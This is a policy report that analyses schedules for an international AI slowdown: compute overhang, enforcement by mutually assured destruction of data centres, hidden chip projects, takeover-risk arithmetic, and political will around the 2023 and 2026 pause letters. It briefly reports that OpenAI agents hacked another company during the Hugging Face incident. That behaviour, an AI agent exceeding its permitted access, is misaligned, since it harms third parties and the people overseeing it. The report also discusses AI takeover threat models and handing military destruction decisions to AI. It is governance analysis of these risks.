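| Policy | Share of progress a hidden project could use | Share of safety-relevant information the public gets |
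|---|---|---|
| Publish almost all research | 38% | 90% |
| Isolate auditors and release redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolate auditors and release only occasional yes-or-no signals | 7% | 0% |

Plan A adopts the most open policy, partly because good decisions about scaling depend on the information it makes available. A simple pause could work with less information, since inspectors would only need to know that nobody was training a new model.

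### The overhang objection

Forethought mainly objects that Plan A's safety measures would make a breakdown more dangerous. The AI Futures Project's own rule implies that Plan A's 10,000-fold growth in computing power by 2040 would make an intelligence explosion about 600 times faster, so one that would have taken a year might take a day. The fourth-root rule in the earlier backfire model implies that the same growth in investment would speed up software progress only tenfold.

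Extra computing power would also allow more companies and countries to start a dangerously fast intelligence explosion. If one did so in secret, it might have superintelligence within a week. Each government would therefore have a reason to cheat first, out of fear that another was about to.

How much the risk of a breakdown matters depends on the danger without a deal. Suppose a deal reduces the chance of an AI takeover to 5% if it lasts, but breaks down half the time. If the chance without a deal is 10%, the deal increases the overall risk when the chance of a takeover after a breakdown exceeds 15%. If the chance without a deal is 80%, the deal reduces the overall risk to about 53% even if every breakdown leads to a takeover. Forethought makes the same point with its own figures, and still thinks Plan A reduces takeover risk overall.

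Another commentator doubts that speed matters so much. On this view, the risk depends largely on how well people can align AI when the explosion starts, and they would learn more about that in each year of the deal. The humans and AI systems involved might also choose to go more slowly than their computers allowed. This view favours front-loading, for the reason Lifland gave, unless the deal breaks down when the world has the overhang but research with strong models has not yet produced much.

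### Mutually assured compute destruction

*AI 2040* anticipates this problem and proposes ensuring that the extra computers would not survive a breakdown of the agreement. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. If one country broke the agreement, the other could cut off the messages and destroy the data centres. Ideally, the owners would destroy the equipment themselves as they left, so that no bombing would be needed.

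Each side would store a smaller stock of chips to return to afterwards. Under the deal, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%. The stored chips would restore the old split of 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else.

Forethought sees problems at each stage of enforcement. Inspectors would have to detect a violation within hours, because an intelligence explosion lasting a day would be over before a slower investigation finished. The country that cheated could copy its models and new algorithms elsewhere before losing its computers. It might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend the sites. If a third power such as Europe caught up and put some of its data centres near the United States and some near China, neither country could destroy them all without the other's help.

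The hardest part may be persuading a government to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because Russia would retaliate if the United States attacked. By the same logic, China would leave American data centres alone because it feared losing its own, which is the opposite of what Plan A needs. China would also have less to gain, since its computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. Governments would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would mean most of the physical economy.

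As a partial solution, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval once the overhang is large enough. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also give AI control over a major military decision before handoff, possibly during the years meant for finding out whether AI can be trusted with such decisions.

Forethought would rather freeze hardware first because governments could easily reverse that choice. They can add computers later if slow software progress turns out to be too dangerous. If they build computers first and then discover that they can't verify or enforce the deal, they have to destroy enormously valuable hardware. The main disadvantages of freezing hardware first are that companies would have less computing power for safer methods, and that algorithms leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do.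 Better information security would reduce the leaks, as would favoring algorithms that work only on very large computers.

### Hidden projects

Under Plan A, governments would first take control of the few factories that can make advanced chips, then trace existing chips through customer records and move them to monitored sites. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Inspectors might miss 1.5% of chips, a figure that allows for both sides' best efforts to cheat. One AI Futures Project member's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power.

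In the scenario's version of such a project, China hides the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a common AI chip, out of roughly 200 million worldwide. The project would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies could have done in one. An author explained that computing power is a key driver of progress, and the hidden project has very little of it. The time needed also depends on how many algorithms leak from legitimate research.

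Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total computing power, and larger than the whole hidden project in the scenario. The smugglers had to evade only American export controls, whereas under Plan A both governments would be looking for hidden chips. But customer records are least useful for tracing smuggled chips, and a government that wanted to cheat might already know where they were.

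If all 660,000 chips stayed hidden, they would make up about 0.33% of the scenario's 200 million, within the 0.5% estimate. Even the top of Epoch's range would be about 0.8%, below the 1.5% allowance. The estimates for Plan A therefore look reasonable as shares of the world total. But as the total grows, inspectors must account for a larger share of it to rule out a hidden project of a given size. For a project of 500,000 chips, that share is 99.75% when the total is 200 million and 99.9975% when the total is 100 times larger.

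The co-author who compared openness policies estimates a chance of about 20% that a hidden project in Plan A overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force governments to abandon their schedule. This estimate is a personal judgment and accounts for the possibility that nobody attempts a serious project.

Front-loading reduces how much a hidden project can gain by cheating. A project with 100,000 chips gains little if everyone else already has expert-level AI. If the rest of the world has stopped at a low level, the same project might become the most advanced in the world after some years of improving its algorithms. One *AI 2040* author gives this as a reason to hesitate over a long halt. However, hidden projects are harder to detect when capabilities are held at a high level.

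### Whether a long pause avoids these problems

The strongest practical argument for a long pause is that inspectors could enforce much of it by counting chips and arithmetic operations, without judging whether a model was aligned. Scher and colleagues propose a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, which is less than developers used for some models released in 2025. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At half their usual peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and four years to reach the ban.

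However, better algorithms can produce a stronger model with the same amount of computing. A ban at 10²⁴ operations therefore permits stronger models each year, unless researchers stop finding improvements. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would then have to decide which research counts, so some of the difficult judgments return. Critics worry that such a ban would require intrusive surveillance, since the line between ordinary computer science and dangerous AI research is unclear.

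Overhang also grows during this kind of pause if companies keep making better chips. The overhang makes the forbidden capability level cheaper to reach, and Calero argues that it also raises the reward for breaking the rules, since a violator can make a bigger jump in capabilities. Letting capabilities rise slowly would use up some of the overhang and reduce that reward, whereas a pause that limits only training uses up none of it.

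In the twelve-step example, a company at step 0 needed 26 months to reach the limit. If computing power had grown 100-fold and progress were 25 times faster, that company would need about a month, and one at step 12 would need less than three days. The low hold still gives inspectors more time, but a month is little time to detect a secret project and agree on a response.

Overhang doesn't necessarily cause a sudden rise. AI Impacts argues that a limit on computing power leads to faster progress later only if governments suddenly lift it or developers evade it, and only if developers can then largely catch up. A pause that ends in a gradual, enforced climb would avoid the jump. The back-loaded schedule is poorly suited to a gradual climb because it relies on the accumulated computers and methods to complete the whole rise in two years.

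Governments could go further and dismantle the chip supply chain. One commenter on *AI 2040* suggests destroying the most advanced factories, the machines that print circuits and the equipment used to make those machines, along with many existing chips. The overhang would then stop growing, and inspectors would mainly have to watch for new factories. One of *AI 2040*'s authors thinks this might be at least as good as Plan A. But *AI 2040*'s concern about hidden projects would be greatest here, because a secret stock of 100,000 chips would be worth far more in a world that had stopped making them.

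## Forecasts and history of political will

A planned six-year slowdown could end early if an election, a war or the discovery of a secret project led governments to abandon it. Developers might then lose the years they had set aside for work with strong models.

### Forecasts of how long a deal would last

Lifland estimates a 35–40% chance that an international deal would decline within five years, a figure mentioned in the comparison of Plan A with Plan S. The deal could dissolve, or it could survive on paper while losing much of its effect, and he considers these outcomes about equally likely. This is a personal estimate with wide error bars. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that *AI 2040*'s own analysis gives a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

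If both figures describe the same deal, they imply that its yearly risk of failure falls over time. With a constant yearly risk that matched Lifland's estimate, the deal would have a 58–64% chance of failing within ten years. For the ten-year risk to be only 48%, the yearly risk has to fall from 8–10% in the first five years to about 3–4% in the next five. That is plausible if the parties most likely to leave do so early, or if better AI helps to stabilise the deal. Together, the two figures give a risk of about 40% over six years.

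These forecasts also assume that governments sign the deal. According to Friedman, *AI 2040*'s individual authors give Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening. Governments that signed it would have to be far more worried about AI than governments are now, so today's politics may be a poor guide to how long they would stick to it.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the view that a complete pause would almost certainly collapse "within a few years (or decades)" and the race would resume, perhaps in worse conditions. That range is too wide to help anyone choose a schedule, since front-loading makes much more sense for a three-year pause than for a thirty-year one.

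Carlsmith thinks restraint could work for at least a few years but doubts it could last for decades, partly because algorithms keep improving. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the frontier stopped advancing, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Carlsmith expects a pause to slow algorithmic progress considerably, since fewer people and chips would be working on capabilities.

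### The record of arms control

Astral Codex Ten calls arms control the clearest precedent. START and its successor New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, together lasted a few decades. Tensions over Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The United States suspended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles a little more than thirty years after it took effect. Russia followed within a day (Creighton, 2019, *The Breakdown of the INF*).

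One of these three arrangements failed within five years, a rate close to Lifland's estimate. But with only three cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The sample also leaves out agreements that never began, such as the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology after the Second World War.

An agreement can also fail while remaining in force. Carlsmith's example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective means of verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme for years despite the treaty. This is an extreme case of the impairment that makes up about half of Lifland's estimate.

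Better inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme, but they could not have kept the United States in the Iran deal, which it left by choice. Friedman argues that inspectors can establish whether a country has broken the rules, but not why it should keep accepting those rules as its leaders, technology and relative power change. Any six-year slowdown would include one or two American presidential elections.

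Broken agreements are also hard to repair. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts more than five years of failed attempts to restore the Iran deal fully after the American withdrawal. If an AI deal collapsed, the parties might have only months to repair it before developers racing each other built dangerous systems.

### Why a country might stay or leave

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does.

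In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Extinction is valued at 0, a world led by your country at 1, and a world in which both countries held back and survived at *w*. If the rival is holding back, rushing has an expected value of 0.5 and holding back has an expected value of 0.9*w*, so your country should keep to the deal if *w* is above about 0.56.

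Successful safety research could upset this balance. Suppose it lowered the risk of rushing from 50% to 20%, with the other figures unchanged. A country would then keep to the deal only if *w* was above about 0.89. A front-loaded schedule that worked well could therefore increase the temptation to leave the deal, although the race that followed would be less dangerous. Governments also act on their own beliefs about the risk, so a leader who thinks it is negligible may want to race even if everyone else has stopped.

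Disputes are another danger. One critic of the AI Futures Project's deal points out that it has detailed plans for destroying computers but no procedure for settling disagreements before either side resorts to that. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents shout and bargain until they agree. Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, and that even the loose version is better than no deal.

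Each increase in capabilities can cause such a dispute. Carlsmith adds that an international body would need to see a country's most sensitive methods to judge whether its next model was safe, and the country would expect its rivals to learn them too. A front-loaded schedule requires most of these approvals in the first two years, when the parties have had the least time to build trust.

### The example with an early collapse

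Suppose the deal in the six-year worked example collapses at the end of year three. Companies then race, spending six months at their current level and six months at each level above it, and hand over at the end whether or not they are ready. Safety research continues at the usual rate for each level.

| | Front-loaded | Even | Back-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level when the deal collapses | 3 | 2 | 1 |
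| Research done by then | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Months of racing before handoff | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Research done by handoff | 19 | 11.5 | 10 |
| Total risk | 41.8% | 57.3% | 61.5% |

Front-loading still does best, and its lead over the even schedule grows from about 8 percentage points to almost 16. The assumption that back-loaded developers do most of their safety research during the race probably understates their risk. If companies stopped doing safety research during the race, the total risks would be about 52%, 78% and 86%.

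A different weakness of the front-loaded world is that it resumes racing from a higher level. It has six months to negotiate a new deal, compared with twelve in the even world and eighteen in the back-loaded world. If the front-loaded deal could never be repaired, the even one would still need about a 57% chance of immediate repair to do equally well. The back-loaded schedule would do worse even if repair were certain, because its total risk is 45% when the deal lasts.

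Overhang could also make a race from level 3 more dangerous. If it added a one-off chance of catastrophe of more than about 27%, front-loading would lose its advantage over the even schedule. Someone who takes the larger estimates of overhang seriously could easily believe the added risk would be that high.

An early collapse can also reverse the ranking. When developers believed that level 3 carried a 3% yearly risk of losing control but the true risk was 15%, the even schedule did best. The next table adds a collapse after year three to both cases.

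| Yearly risk at level 3 | Deal | Front-loaded | Even | Back-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Lasts six years | 21.8% | 30.0% | 45.0% |
| 3% | Collapses | 41.8% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| 15% | Lasts six years | 53.9% | 46.2% | 51.8% |
| 15% | Collapses | 52.2% | 60.1% | 63.9% |

With the higher risk, front-loading goes from worst to best if the deal collapses, because the collapse cuts short the time spent at level 3 and the other two worlds have done very little research by then. With a 40% chance of collapse after year three, the even schedule is only slightly better, at 51.8% against 53.2% for front-loading. If the chance of collapse is above about 49%, front-loading is better even though developers have badly misjudged the danger.

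### Saving restraint for later

So far this report has assumed that the chance of collapse is the same under every schedule. But the schedule may affect how willing governments are to restrain AI.

Carlsmith calls widespread political will the first and most central bottleneck to serious restraint, and thinks it could change dramatically. As AI transforms the economy, its power becomes harder to deny, evidence of danger accumulates, and more people feel the effects in their own lives. Carlsmith points to the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people, as a sign of what governments can do once they take a threat seriously.

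If will grows in this way, governments can ask for more restraint later than they can now. Bostrom describes how acting too soon could also damage the later effort, because people might decide that an early pause had been pointless and refuse another when it would be useful. Even a call for a pause could do harm if governments ignored it and no catastrophe followed, because the people who made it would lose credibility.

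One critic answers that a pause in 2023 might have seemed pointless in hindsight, but a pause in 2026 probably wouldn't. This is partly a claim about how dangerous AI already is.

More alarm may not mean more restraint. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* argues that a government that barely thinks about superintelligence might still slow AI because voters fear for their jobs. Once it sees AI as a source of decisive military power, it may treat China as the threat and race. Only a government that goes on to conclude that superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it has a strong reason to stop. On this view, the political will to slow AI could fall before it rises, and a plan to wait for more alarm could reach its planned hold on capabilities when that will is lowest.

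A disaster builds political will for a slowdown only if people blame the AI. If they blame terrorists or a hostile state, the natural response is to build stronger AI for defence. The essay therefore recommends preparing the public in advance to interpret such events, because within days people will be arguing about what they mean.

### Starting early

A planned late hold might also never happen. The AI Futures Project says the government could change its mind, or experts could take so long to agree that AI had reached the chosen milestone that companies would already have passed more dangerous ones.

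If the front-loaded hold in the worked example never begins, companies reach level 3 after two years, spend six months there and hand over with only 9 units of research done. Total risk is then about 65%, compared with 21.8% if the hold goes ahead. The even schedule's risk is 30%, so front-loading is better than the even schedule only if the hold is at least 81% likely. Front-loading is better than the back-loaded schedule if the hold is more than about 46% likely.

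This comparison assumes that under the other two schedules, governments will keep the restraint they have already imposed. That assumption is generous, but keeping a rule in force may well be easier than introducing one just as AI becomes most profitable. The AI Futures Project also expects early pacing to set a precedent and to teach governments how to pace AI competently.

Its members disagree about how soon to start. Their median forecasts for the Automated Coder milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and they are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by then. Some think beginning now would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only weakly good. They all want to try a moderate version immediately so that governments get some practice.

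Restraint that becomes popular could also last too long. Bostrom compares launching AGI to getting into cold water, which a swimmer can always put off for another minute. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group may find its own reasons to delay. Competition would probably prevent this, but a single international body with broad powers might not face any.

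An overrun is much more dangerous at a high level of capability. If the front-loaded hold in the worked example continued for ten extra years, total risk would rise from about 22% to 35%, because each year adds to the chance of losing control. Ten extra years at level 1 would add only about a 1% chance of losing control.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), but the leading companies did not pause.

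Opponents later used the 2023 letter to make the kind of argument Bostrom describes. When Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause in June 2026, the Internet Governance Project observed in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) that three years had passed, AI had spread, and "humans are still around". The letter was useful to opponents even though it had not predicted extinction within three years.

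The institute still built a broad coalition after the failed call. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former US national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry among the supporters of a later statement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who backed it, said it wasn't a call for a ban or moratorium in the usual sense. The earlier failure may have made campaigners more cautious about what they asked for. It isn't possible to know whether support would have been stronger without the 2023 letter.

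No pause followed, so the case also provides no evidence about Bostrom's other worry, that people would turn against pausing after a pause that seemed useless.

### The 2026 letter

The next big push for a slowdown came from inside the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces it to a series of alarming disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for almost two decades. In June, Anthropic reported that its AI wrote more than 80% of the company's code. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents also hacked another company, Modal Labs.

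The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By the time Willison (2026) wrote about it in early August, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

An early tally in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Far fewer people signed than in 2023, but those who did were asking for a limit on their own industry.

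They were also asking for less. They wanted tools for slowing down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares, a prominent supporter of halting AI development, complained that the wording played down the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without agreeing on the risks or on when to act.

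The letter also hides disagreements among its signatories that would matter under a real deal. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another signatory from OpenAI promised to fight any permanent pause. Amodei signed even though he opposes a pause. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but weak evidence that they would support using it for six years.

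Some opinions changed after the Hugging Face incident. Mowshowitz had thought it was too early to force a slowdown, but then concluded that OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe alignment problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". After the letter, Kokotajlo became substantially more optimistic that the world would choose one of the more careful plans. These reactions support Carlsmith's expectation that political will grows as the evidence becomes more direct, at least among people who already follow AI closely.

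Commercial motives make support for a pause harder to interpret. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before its June call for a pause. A leading company might benefit from a rule that kept every company at its current level. Employees' motives may differ from their employers', though many employees own shares.

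### What governments did

Governments moved less than the companies' staff. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that President Trump backed away from an executive order on AI in May 2026 under pressure from technology billionaires, even though much of his political base favoured regulation. In June he signed a weaker order, which set up a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models. In response, David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, put America's lead at six to nine months and warned that "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

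These events fit the essay on government alarm better than they fit the idea that political will grows steadily. Axios credits the Mythos disclosure with pushing the administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for new models. But Mythos looked like a powerful weapon, and a government can respond to a weapon by wanting to have it first. The Hugging Face incident, in which the AI itself did the damage, was much closer to a warning that makes people want restraint.

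Financial stakes may have the opposite effect. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on optimism about AI. If that share keeps growing, each year of delay makes it more expensive for a government to announce that capabilities will stop rising, which a front-loaded schedule requires in year two.

There is little sign of international institutions capable of supporting a deal. Chatham House, a British think tank, finds that no international institution has made substantial progress on governing AI, and that most lack the means to enforce limits on powerful states and companies. As of December 2026, no government had imposed a general slowdown, so there was no direct evidence of how political will changes during one.

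The closest precedent is OpenAI, which paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident and gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra a few months later. Grace would expect this if pausing once makes it easier to pause again. But each decision followed a new and serious problem, so OpenAI might have given up the release even if it had never paused training.
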